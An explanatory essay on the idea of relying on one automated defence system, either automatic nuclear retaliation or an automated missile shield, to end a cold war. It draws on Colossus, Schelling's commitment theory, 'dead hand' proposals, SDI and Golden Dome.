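# Relying on a single automated defence system to stabilise an arms race and end a cold war

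## What it means to rest a country's defence on one automated system

An automated defence system stops or responds to an attack without waiting for a human order. Under the proposal to rely on a single such system, a country would trust it so completely that no rival could gain by attacking, other armed forces could shrink, and a cold war (a long rivalry in which the main powers arm against each other without fighting directly) would no longer serve a purpose. The proposal usually concerns nuclear weapons, because they do the most harm and leave the least time to decide.

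The plainest example is *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. A scientist named Charles Forbin builds a computer that, in EBSCO's summary of the plot, reacts automatically to nuclear aggression against the United States of North America. The President expects a safer world and gives the computer irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal, and nobody can turn it off. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted his announcement that since eight o'clock that morning a machine had been responsible for "the defense of the Nation, and with it the defense of the free world". The Americans then learn that the Soviet Union has a computer of the same kind, Guardian. Universal's film of the book, which opened in New York in May 1970 according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, keeps this outline. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* relates that in the film the President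 praises his new machine as the perfect defence system, and Colossus itself then detects Guardian.

The designers deliberately left out an off switch. In the humorous essay *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Pynadath (2007) points out that they closed the machine to all human interference, presumably with Soviet interference in mind. There is a real argument for this, because if the owner can disarm a deterrent, an enemy might trick or frighten the owner into doing so. The President's announcement is about safety, though, and reducing the armed forces is a further step. Pynadath jokingly asks why the Air Force would pay for a program that put the entire military out of work.

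Taken seriously, the proposal is a chain of four claims:

1. The system makes a successful attack on the country impossible, or makes any attack suicidal.
2. So no one attacks.
3. So the country can cut its other forces, including its conventional (non-nuclear) ones.
4. So the rivalry winds down.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. A rival might attack even if the machine worked perfectly, because its leaders had not heard of the machine, did not believe in it, or thought they were under attack. Even if nobody ever fired a missile at the country, it might still need an army to help an ally whose border province a neighbour had seized. Even if the country could safely cut its army, the machine might frighten the rival into building weapons faster than before. The rivalry could also end for reasons unrelated to weapons, and people would then wrongly credit the machine.

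A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 41 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why good evidence that a machine can deter an attack does little by itself to show that it can end a cold war.

The reasoning has a precedent in actual policy. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly to avoid the expense of matching the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, as Colby and Gerson recount in *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays on the history and meaning of the term. He kept human commanders in charge but hoped for much the same saving.

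### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence prevents an attack by shaping what the attacker expects to get from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in return. The American strategist Bernard Brodie applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), arguing that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities and that no victory would be worth having if the victim could reply in kind. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example by using a fortress or an interceptor that destroys incoming missiles.

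Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker believes the victim will carry out its threat, perhaps after its cities are already destroyed and retaliation can no longer save anyone. Deterrence by denial works if the attacker believes the equipment will work. If deterrence fails, a good defence still saves lives, while a retaliatory force can only kill more people.

### Striking first and striking second

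A few weeks after Brodie's book, another American, William Borden, published *There Will Be No Time*, with a much darker forecast. He expected a nuclear war to be fought between bases, and thought the winner would destroy the enemy's nuclear forces at the outset and could leave the cities for later. An attack meant to disarm the opponent is called a first strike, and retaliation by the forces that survive it is called a second strike.

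For some years American planners did not fully connect their bomb counts with their fear of surprise attack. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, yet officials still feared such an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation (a think tank that worked for the US Air Force), showed why the count could mislead. Before a war, American bombers were to fly to overseas bases, where they would be parked close together beside their fuel. He calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers there. Deterrence by punishment therefore depends on the weapons that would still be usable after the worst attack the enemy could make. The US Navy used this reasoning to argue for its own submarines. If 60 hidden missiles have a 90 per cent survival rate, 54 remain after an attack, which is more than the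 50 left from a force of 1,000 with a 5 per cent survival rate.

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if no one is left to order their use. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders, or cuts the communications, on which retaliation depends. It targets nuclear command and control: the sensors, communications, people and rules through which a country orders its nuclear weapons to fire or keeps them from firing. A country can hide its submarines and still lose a president whose location is known. This vulnerability accounts for much of the appeal of a machine that can retaliate alone.

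A country can also try to escape a first strike by launching on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. American plans in the 1950s went further, to pre-emption, which meant launching on signs that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Eisenhower took some comfort in knowing that commanders could recall bombers, whereas bombers left on the ground might be destroyed there. A ballistic missile in flight could not be recalled. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, saw a danger even with bombers, and in April 1958 he pointed out that meteors and electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radars too. If both air forces took off in response to such images and met over the Arctic, each would conclude that the other was attacking.

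### Two kinds of stability

Strategists borrowed the word "stability" from physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers after a disturbance, but they have never agreed on exactly what it covers. In a volume edited by Colby and Gerson, James Acton reports three usages distinguished by the American official Edward Warner. The narrowest is the absence of reasons to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. Those who propose relying on a single trusted machine start from the narrowest usage and promise the broadest, which is a lot to expect of one system.

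Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Wohlstetter compared its absence to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever shoots first survives and the other dies, so waiting is reckless even for a man who has no wish to shoot. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea into a theory of how a nuclear war might start between two sides that both wanted peace. Each might strike because it feared that the other was about to strike out of the same fear. He judged a balance by whether either side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate, which equal numbers of weapons did not settle.

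Let peace be a loss of 0, S the loss from being struck first, and F the loss from striking first and taking whatever reply the enemy can still make. A government that puts the chance of an enemy attack at p expects to lose pS by waiting and F by striking, so striking looks better once p exceeds F/S. If S is 100 and the enemy's weapons are so exposed that F is only 20, that threshold is 20 per cent, but if the weapons are safe enough to make F 95, it rises to 95 per cent. The whole case for a guaranteed reply in a crisis is that it pushes F towards S. However, the formula takes p as given, and a false alarm raises p.

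Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought the best thing about secure weapons was that they would "gain time to think in periods of tension". Launch on warning gives up that time. An automatic system is a third way to secure retaliation. Engineers and officials do all the thinking before the crisis, when they write the system's rules.

Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons. Crisis stability does not guarantee it, as an American panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed early on, in 1955. The panel foresaw a time, probably from the mid-1960s, when each country could destroy the other no matter who struck first. That balance is stable by Schelling's test, but the panel called it a period of instability, "fraught with danger", and urged the government to push every promising technology to delay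 it or escape from it. A balance that removed the incentive to attack could therefore still drive an arms race. This is a problem for the proposal, because its first two claims are about attack and its last is about rivalry.

### How much the machine does

"Automated" covers a wide range of arrangements, and four steps are enough to tell them apart. In the case of an incoming missile they look like this:

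1. The machine informs. Radar and satellite data appear on a screen, and people work out what they mean and what to do.
2. The machine recommends. It reports a probable attack and proposes a response, which happens only if a person orders it.
3. The machine acts unless a person vetoes. It starts a countdown to the response, and an officer can stop it.
4. The machine acts alone. When set conditions are met, the response follows, and no one has a say at that moment.

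The steps are less distinct in practice than on paper. An officer with only eight seconds to overrule a computer is in almost the same position as one who cannot overrule it. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and if everyone always follows a system's recommendations, the system is in effect making the decisions. The scale also applies to each task separately. A country can let computers sort radar signals without human help and still require a head of state to order a launch.

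Colossus goes beyond the last step because its owners cannot switch it off. A machine that acts alone during an attack may still have a switch that its owners can use in peacetime, and most real proposals for automation assume one. The President in the novel gives up both the decision in a crisis and the power to change his mind later. The possibility that people will be dead or too slow to decide may justify giving up the first, but it does not justify giving up the second.

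Relying on one machine also raises the problem of a single point of failure, a component whose failure makes the whole system fail. A president who alone can order retaliation is a single point of failure, which an enemy can exploit with a decapitation strike. An automatic system removes that weakness but may make a computer the new single point of failure. Duplicate computers help against a broken part, but much less against a common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a software error shared by all the copies, disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

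### Retaliation and shield

The description so far fits two quite different systems. Automatic retaliation, which deters by punishment, is a nuclear response that a machine launches when set conditions are met, with no human decision at that moment. An automated shield, which deters by denial, is a missile defence in which computers control detection, targeting and firing.

Errors have very different consequences for a missile shield and an automatic retaliatory system. A shield that fires at a false alarm wastes interceptors and may bring down an aircraft, whereas automatic retaliation to a false alarm starts a nuclear war. In a real attack, every warhead that the shield misses may destroy a city, but a retaliatory system that fails to fire makes no difference to the cities already hit, because deterrence has already failed. The shield therefore has to work well during an attack by an enemy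 that has studied it, while the retaliatory system has to convince the enemy for decades that it would work, ideally without ever firing. This makes the retaliatory system's reliability especially hard to demonstrate, even to its owners.

Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that an enemy has no reason to attack if no attack can prevent the reply. Supporters of an automated shield would rather intercept the missiles than retaliate, and think that only computers can do so in the minutes available. Critics of both argue that a defence no one can stop can turn a fault or a misreading into a war that nobody chose. The extreme case is the Doomsday Machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn. Others take a middle position and would automate the warning, the communications and nearly everything else, but leave the launch decision to a human being, as the Soviet Union by most accounts did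 with a system called Perimeter.

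## The case for automatic retaliation

Retaliation cannot save cities that an enemy has already destroyed, and it might provoke another attack on whatever is left. A leader who cares only about what happens next therefore has little reason to fire. The enemy can work this out beforehand, so it may not believe the threat meant to deter it.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, gives another reason to doubt that a government would retaliate with nuclear weapons. To the extent that a taboo on nuclear weapons exists, a country that used them would expect political, economic and social penalties. Those penalties would hardly matter to a government whose cities had already been destroyed, but they could matter a good deal if the attack were small or fell on an ally.

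A computer launches when its conditions are met, even if launching would do no good, unless its programmers have made those conditions account for the harm a launch would do. Supporters of automatic retaliation see this as its main virtue, because the enemy only has to judge whether the machine is on and whether it works, rather than guess what a grieving or frightened president would decide.

### Binding oneself

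The underlying idea, which Schelling discusses in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a house buyer can do better by having fewer options. If she says that $300,000 is her limit, the seller knows she may be bluffing. But if she can prove that she cannot pay more, the seller must take the offer or lose the sale.

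Soldiers have long known a version of this. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, and the enemy may advance for that reason. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to consider fighting people who cannot retreat. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, also cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine.

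The usual model for a nuclear crisis is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the car, provided that the other sees him do it. Suppose that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, that each loses 100 if they crash, and that neither gains or loses anything if both swerve. A driver who knows that the other cannot swerve must choose between losing 1 and losing 100, so he swerves. But he would also swerve if he thought there was more than a 1 per cent chance that the other would keep going.

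Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated launch system comes closer than anything else a government can do to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, lists five ways theorists have thought states could tie their own hands: creating a risk that a crisis gets out of control, making alliance commitments, posting small "tripwire" forces abroad whose deaths would draw their country into a war, appearing mad, and making the response automatic. With treaties, tripwires or a reputation for madness, somebody still has to give the order and may refuse. Giving the decision to a computer removes that person. Reiter writes, in a passage Schwartz and Horowitz quote, that this solves the commitment problem because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

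Schelling advised Stanley Kubrick on the script of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the film that made automatic retaliation famous, in which a computer sets off a doomsday machine at the first sign of an attack. Schelling was more careful than the film. *The Art of Commitment* allowed that a country would not be crazy to arrange matters so that it had to carry out its threat, provided the enemy understood exactly what would happen if it broke the rule and had enough control over itself to avoid breaking it. He also thought such an arrangement hard to make believable, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find some way to give them "one more chance".

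A government can easily claim that its response is automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance as shrewd deterrence. Schelling supposed that Khrushchev might not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time, and thought the United States ought to get something less idiosyncratic for the 50 billion dollars a year it spent on defence.

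Some governments wrote automatic responses into their orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without government orders, and to treat any order to stop as false. The Swiss had given every soldier a similar instruction in 1940. French commentators later proposed legal arrangements to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. These measures keep a captured or frightened government from stopping the response, as the missing off switch does in *Colossus*, but they still rely on people to carry them out.

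How much this helps depends on what the threat is meant to protect. Schelling drew a rough distinction, which he called very tentative, between a country's own territory and everywhere else. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia for the sake of France. His theory is therefore mainly about defending allies, while the proposal to rely on one trusted machine is mainly about defending the homeland, where an enemy has the least reason to doubt a government's will to fight. The commitment argument is strongest for an automatic nuclear response to an attack on an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz presented this kind of case to British citizens and members of Parliament, and found somewhat inconsistent evidence that automation made a threat more believable or more effective. An attack on an ally is probably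 also the hardest kind to define in advance.

Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states do not want this solution, because governments prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of wars they would regret, even if this makes their threats less convincing. He thinks leaders avoid tying their hands partly because some ways of doing so would work, and would leave them unable to back out of the wrong war. They would rather show resolve through costly steps taken beforehand, which leave the later choice open. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) argues that no state, including the Soviet Union with Perimeter, has given a computer the power to start a war on its own.

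If he is right, the machine is harder to use, though this doesn't refute the logic of commitment. A rival who knows that governments are reluctant to build such systems has reason to doubt a government that says it has built one. People still have to design the system, turn it on and leave any override alone. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more credible with a test or demonstration, or with public and private statements. They think that even an uncertain claim might have some effect, as the arithmetic of deterrence also suggests.

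### How likely retaliation has to be

Let p be the chance that an attacker suffers retaliation, L the loss that retaliation would cause it, and G what it would gain from the attack. An attack is a bad bet when

p × L > G

The chance p is the product of three chances: that enough weapons survive the attack, that someone with the authority and means to order a reply also survives, and that this person chooses to fire. Suppose the weapons are fairly safe and the leaders fairly determined, but the attacker has a good chance of killing the leaders or cutting them off. If the three chances are then 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, p is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22.

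A machine that could detect the attack and launch by itself would not need leaders to survive or give their consent. If it never failed, p would rise to 0.9, the chance that the weapons survive. If it worked only nine times in ten, p would still be 0.81. So automation roughly quadruples the chance of retaliation in this example without adding any missiles.

But now suppose that L is 100 and G is 5. Any p above 0.05 is enough to make the attack a bad bet. At 0.22 the attacker expects to lose about 22 in order to gain 5, and at 0.9 it expects to lose 90 in order to gain 5. A government that can do this sum stays at home either way. The machine changes the decision only where p would otherwise have been below 0.05, as in the second and third rows here:

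| Situation (L = 100, G = 5) | Weapons survive | Command survives | Leaders fire | Expected loss, human decision | Expected loss, perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large force, exposed command | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 22 | 90 |
| Small force, very exposed command | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2 | 50 |
| Minor attack on an ally | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |

All the figures are invented, but they suggest two kinds of country that might benefit from automatic retaliation. One has a small arsenal and a leadership that an enemy could easily wipe out. The other has weapons that are perfectly safe from attack and wants to threaten nuclear war over stakes so small that nobody believes it would carry out the threat.

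The first kind fits what Horowitz (2026) expects of AI in nuclear forces. He tentatively thinks that the more confident states are that they can strike second, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. War games show some sign of the same impulse. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Reader Supported News) reports that players in nuclear games run by the researcher Schneider often wanted to automate their launch capability completely when they feared a total breakdown of command and control. The games were short and stressful, and players rarely explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended, so the games are better evidence that frightened people want automation than that it would help them.

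A better argument for automatic retaliation by a large nuclear power depends on G, the gain from striking first. G might be very small in calm times, but in a crisis the fear of being struck first, which Schelling described, can make striking first look far more valuable. If G rises to 40, a retaliation probability p of 0.22 no longer deters an attack, but a p of 0.9 does. Near-certain retaliation could therefore matter in a severe crisis, even between two well-armed countries.

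Even then, full automation is only one way of raising p. If the country in the first row protected its leaders and communications well enough to raise its command's chance of surviving from 0.3 to 0.9, p would be about 0.65 with a human still making the decision. That would deter an attacker with a G of 40. Anyone arguing for the machine therefore has to explain why a government could not protect its command in this way, or could not do so in time.

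Deterrence also depends on the attacker's estimate of p, not the defender's. American officials may worry that a surprise attack would kill the president, while Russian officials assume that somebody in Washington or on a submarine would retaliate anyway. In that case, a machine would reassure the Americans without changing Russian behaviour.

### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught in US Air Force nuclear programmes, made the practical case for automatic retaliation in 2019. Their article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", takes its title from the nickname of the Soviet Perimeter system. In the version on the website of the Air Force's Air University, they worry that a president would not have time to retaliate, and say little about whether he would be willing to.

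In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and missiles launched from submarines cut it to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles can fly at five times the speed of sound under their own power, and a RAND engineer quoted in the paper puts their time from launch to impact at perhaps six minutes. Other new cruise missiles are slower but fly low and are hard to see on radar. The paper warns that an enemy could use them to knock out important parts of the American command system ahead of the main attack. In the minutes before impact, the government has to "detect, decide, and direct", in the paper's words.

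Their answer is for the president to decide in peacetime how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They point out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat.

The 2019 article is less committed to this plan than its title suggests, and it sets out three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, so that they had as little time to react as the Americans did and might agree to negotiate. The article admits that AI has failed in numerous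 ways, and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as one learned the board game Go. It ends by saying that the country's choice of option "is not our primary concern".

Five years later, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* made a more definite proposal for a system with two modes. Soon after an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and select a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than the present one and, during an attack, show the president which of these responses fitted best. In automatic mode, the system would select the closest response and authorise it itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch.

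This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, except that the president can reverse the decision. An adversary might try to frighten him into returning the system to manual control during a crisis. But the commitment has to hold once missiles are on their way, and by then he would have little time to change his mind. Unlike the owners of Colossus, he can at least turn the system off in peacetime.

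Much of the proposal does not need the automatic mode. According to the proposal, a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review his options and decide, and presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them for this. Thinking through his choices in advance and practising them would be useful even if no computer could launch a weapon.

They also want several algorithms of different design to perform each task, and all must agree before the data moves on. If they disagree, a person steps in. This is meant to keep a flaw in one algorithm from coinciding with a flaw in another, much as American warning officers already look for a launch with both infrared satellites and radar. The proposal rules out general AI, meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities, and would use only narrow tools for tasks such as reading infrared signals.

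The automatic mode exists for cases in which people are dead or out of time, so there may be nobody to settle a disagreement between the algorithms. If there is nobody, the country does not retaliate. Suppose that three independent algorithms would each recognise a real attack 95 per cent of the time. All three would agree only about 86 per cent of the time. By the arithmetic above, this reduction is worth accepting, because an enemy that stands to lose 100 and gain 5 cares very little whether retaliation is 95 or 86 per cent certain. Designers could make the checks much stricter than that and still deter an attack. But by the same arithmetic, a country with a large and well-hidden force may not need the automatic mode.

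Short warning is mainly a problem if the reply has to start before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines at sea can wait, so having only six minutes of warning matters much less to a government prepared to absorb the attack and answer later. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge this option but say it means accepting many American deaths, damage to the nuclear forces and possibly the loss of the leadership. The case for letting the machine fire therefore rests mostly on the risk that an attack would kill the leaders before they could order a reply.

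Official policy has gone against automatic retaliation. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, promises a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year. Automatic mode would be hard to reconcile with this promise because no person would check the warning or pass on the order, even if, as Lowther and McGiffin could argue, the president has already made his decision when he selects his responses.

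In both versions of their proposal, they support the claim that an automatic system would deter a nuclear attack, but they don't say that it would allow the United States to cut its conventional forces or that it would end the rivalry with Russia and China. They want the system in addition to more weapons. In 2019 they called a new land-based missile and a new nuclear cruise missile necessary, though insufficient, and in the restatement they complain that the United States "has not expanded its arsenal by a single weapon" while its rivals were building. They hope that switching to an automatic system would encourage restraint in a crisis. They describe only one route to arms control, their plan to put rivals under equal time pressure, which they compare to the events behind the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

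Some people make a bigger claim, that AI will transform deterrence as a whole. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Alexander Karp has argued that the atomic age of deterrence is giving way to one built on AI. He is chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces and stands to gain if governments agree with him. If deterrence depends on having better AI than the other side, as his argument implies, a country has to keep improving its systems for as long as its rival does and can't rely on a single trusted machine.

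## The case for an automated missile shield

The automated shield, the second form of the proposal, is meant to protect a country without threatening to kill millions of people. President Ronald Reagan made the best-known case for it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars.

### Reagan's promise

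In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. He objected to relying on it mainly on moral grounds, asking, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" He asked Americans to imagine destroying Soviet missiles before they reached American or allied soil, and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

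He also thought a shield "could pave the way for arms control measures to eliminate the weapons themselves". He didn't explain why, but a missile that will probably be shot down is worth less to its owner, who gives up less by scrapping it. A shield also protects against cheating. If everyone else had disarmed, a government that had hidden twenty missiles could threaten the whole world, unless other countries could shoot most of them down.

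Reagan promised an end to the nuclear threat, but he expected the work to take decades. Until then he wanted to keep and modernise the nuclear deterrent and strengthen conventional forces. About 80 per cent of the speech dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004).

He admitted that defences "paired with offensive systems" could look aggressive. A shield that stops 80 per cent of warheads would let through 200 of 1,000 in a full attack, too many for it to protect its owner. But if the owner struck first and left the enemy only 50 warheads, 10 would get through. The shield might therefore tempt its owner to strike first.

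Reagan answered by offering to share the technology with Moscow, most famously when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. If both countries had shields, a first strike by either would have to get through the other's. Reagan had already told officials, in the classified White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), to describe a jointly managed transition to missile defences, over which Moscow would have no veto. But sharing the technology would also show a rival where to look for the shield's weaknesses.

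### How a layered defence works

A land-based missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of its half-hour flight, the boost phase. It then releases its warheads, perhaps with decoys, and these coast through space for most of the flight, the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase, which lasts about a minute, the warheads fall through the atmosphere. A layered defence attacks in each phase, and each time it has to go through roughly the same steps:

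1. Detect the launch. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket's exhaust.
2. Track the missile. Satellites and radars measure its path and predict where it is going.
3. Tell warheads from decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it flies alongside a heavy warhead, and sensors have to look for small differences in temperature or movement.
4. Assign interceptors. The system matches weapons to targets, so that five interceptors do not chase one warhead while another goes free.
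5. Fire. The interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point and steers itself for the last part of the way.
6. Assess the result. If the target has survived, the next layer tries again.

The boost phase is the most attractive time to attack, because the missile is bright and still carries all its warheads, but it leaves almost no time for a decision. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the satellites need 45 seconds to confirm a launch and work out its course, and an interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. The midcourse phase is longer but more crowded. If 1,000 warheads travel with ten decoys each, the defence has to sort 11,000 objects in about 20 minutes, or roughly nine a second.

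People could still decide in advance when to switch the system on, and might have time to veto a midcourse shot at a single missile. In a large attack, or in the boost phase, the system would have to act without human approval. A rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile in the first minute of flight, so the owners would also have to trust the system not to shoot down peaceful launches.

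The final steering has long been automatic. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a 1999 test in which the part of the interceptor that hits the target guided itself to a collision. However, data from the test range had first brought it close, and the test did not use the planned system's own sensors or battle management, the software that directs the defence. The test showed that the interceptor could hit a target, but it left most of the six steps untested.

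### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. If 1,000 warheads meet a layer that stops 80 per cent of them, 200 get through. A second layer of the same quality leaves 40, and a third leaves 8:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8

Three mediocre layers thus stop 99.2 per cent of the attack, which no single layer could plausibly do. The result is sensitive to the quality of each layer, though:

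| Each layer stops | Left after one layer | Left after two | Left after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 400 | 160 | 64 |
| 80 per cent | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 90 per cent | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that a warhead that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. A decoy that fools one layer's sensors may well fool the others, and all the layers may depend on the same software. Suppose a shared fault disables all three layers in one attack out of ten. On average, 107 warheads would then get through instead of 8, and all 1,000 would get through whenever the fault occurred. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1985 that nobody could trust SDI's software because it could never be tested in a real battle.

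Even if everything works, eight nuclear warheads would hit eight cities, which would be among the worst disasters in history. SDI's supporters replied that the shield only had to deter an attack. *Strategic Defense*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that "perfect technology and 100 percent effectiveness are not required" for that mission. An attacker who wants to disarm the United States has to destroy particular missile silos and command posts. If he needs 900 of his 1,000 warheads to arrive, his plan fails against a single layer that stops 80 per cent, and he can't know in advance which 200 will get through.

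This is a good argument for a different shield from the one Reagan described. If the shield only makes a first strike too uncertain to attempt, its owner still needs weapons for a second strike. The Reagan administration was already moving toward this more limited kind of shield. According to an April 1985 review published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), officials had first presented defence as a possible substitute for nuclear deterrence, and more recently as a way to strengthen it even if some missiles got through. In a May 1985 directive, Reagan tried to keep both ideas. He ruled out merely protecting the retaliatory forces as the goal of the research, but told officials that nuclear retaliation would remain the key element of deterrence for the foreseeable future.

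### Nitze's tests

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms control adviser, proposed three phases for moving from the existing balance to the one Reagan wanted. Michael Krepon summarises them in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010). For ten years, the two powers would cut their nuclear forces deeply while research on defences continued. Then, over a period that might last decades, they would rely more and more on defences. Finally, they would abolish nuclear weapons and keep the shields to guard against cheating, a relationship Nitze called "mutual assured security".

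In addition to requiring that a shield work, Nitze set two conditions for deploying it. The first was that it had to be able to survive an attack. Otherwise, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Standards for 'Star Wars' Modified* (1985), "the defenses would themselves be tempting targets for a first strike". This condition protects crisis stability, because without it an enemy might start a war by blinding a few satellites.

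The second test, meant to protect arms-race stability, was that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Suppose another warhead costs the Soviet Union $10 million. If the Americans can stop it for $5 million, the Soviets spend twice as much as the Americans and gain nothing, so they have a reason to stop building and negotiate. If stopping it costs $20 million, the Americans must either spend twice as much as the Soviets on each extra warhead or accept a weaker shield. The Soviets then have a reason to keep building, and the shield worsens the arms race it was meant to end.

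Within two months, other officials were loosening the tests. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, told the Los Angeles Times that even if defence cost 10 or 100 per cent more than offence, "that should not be decisive". An unnamed State Department official pointed out that the United States was richer than the Soviet Union. Greater wealth might win the United States an arms race, but it wouldn't remove the Soviet incentive to compete. Nitze rejected the official's view but softened the survival test. The shield had to keep working after losing a radar or a satellite, but not every part had to be invulnerable. The directive in May restated the cost test in its strict form.

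Some of SDI's keenest supporters thought Nitze was trying to stop it. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on Nitze's work in these years, quotes Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, as claiming that Nitze's criteria were meant "to kill—not to enhance—the prospects for SDI". Another general, William Burns, replied that they would prevent only a premature deployment. Whatever Nitze's motives, a shield that failed his criteria could not have done what Reagan wanted.

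Analysts could only forecast whether any shield would pass the cost test. An American anti-missile system had failed it fifteen years earlier, because putting several warheads on one missile was a cheap way to overwhelm the system. In 1985 one Pentagon official thought that small, powerful computers might make defence half as expensive as offence within a decade. Soviet writers claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 per cent as much as the shield, but the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* dismissed that figure as extreme. SDI never settled the question. The editors who introduce Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) for students say the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

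### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea on 27 January 2025, when he ordered a national shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. He later named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs the programme, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion and moved completion to 2035.

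According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, 44 interceptors in Alaska and California guard the United States against long-range missiles, and even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them. They can attack missiles only in midcourse. Golden Dome is meant to link these and other existing weapons in one network and add interceptors in orbit that could attack missiles during the boost phase.

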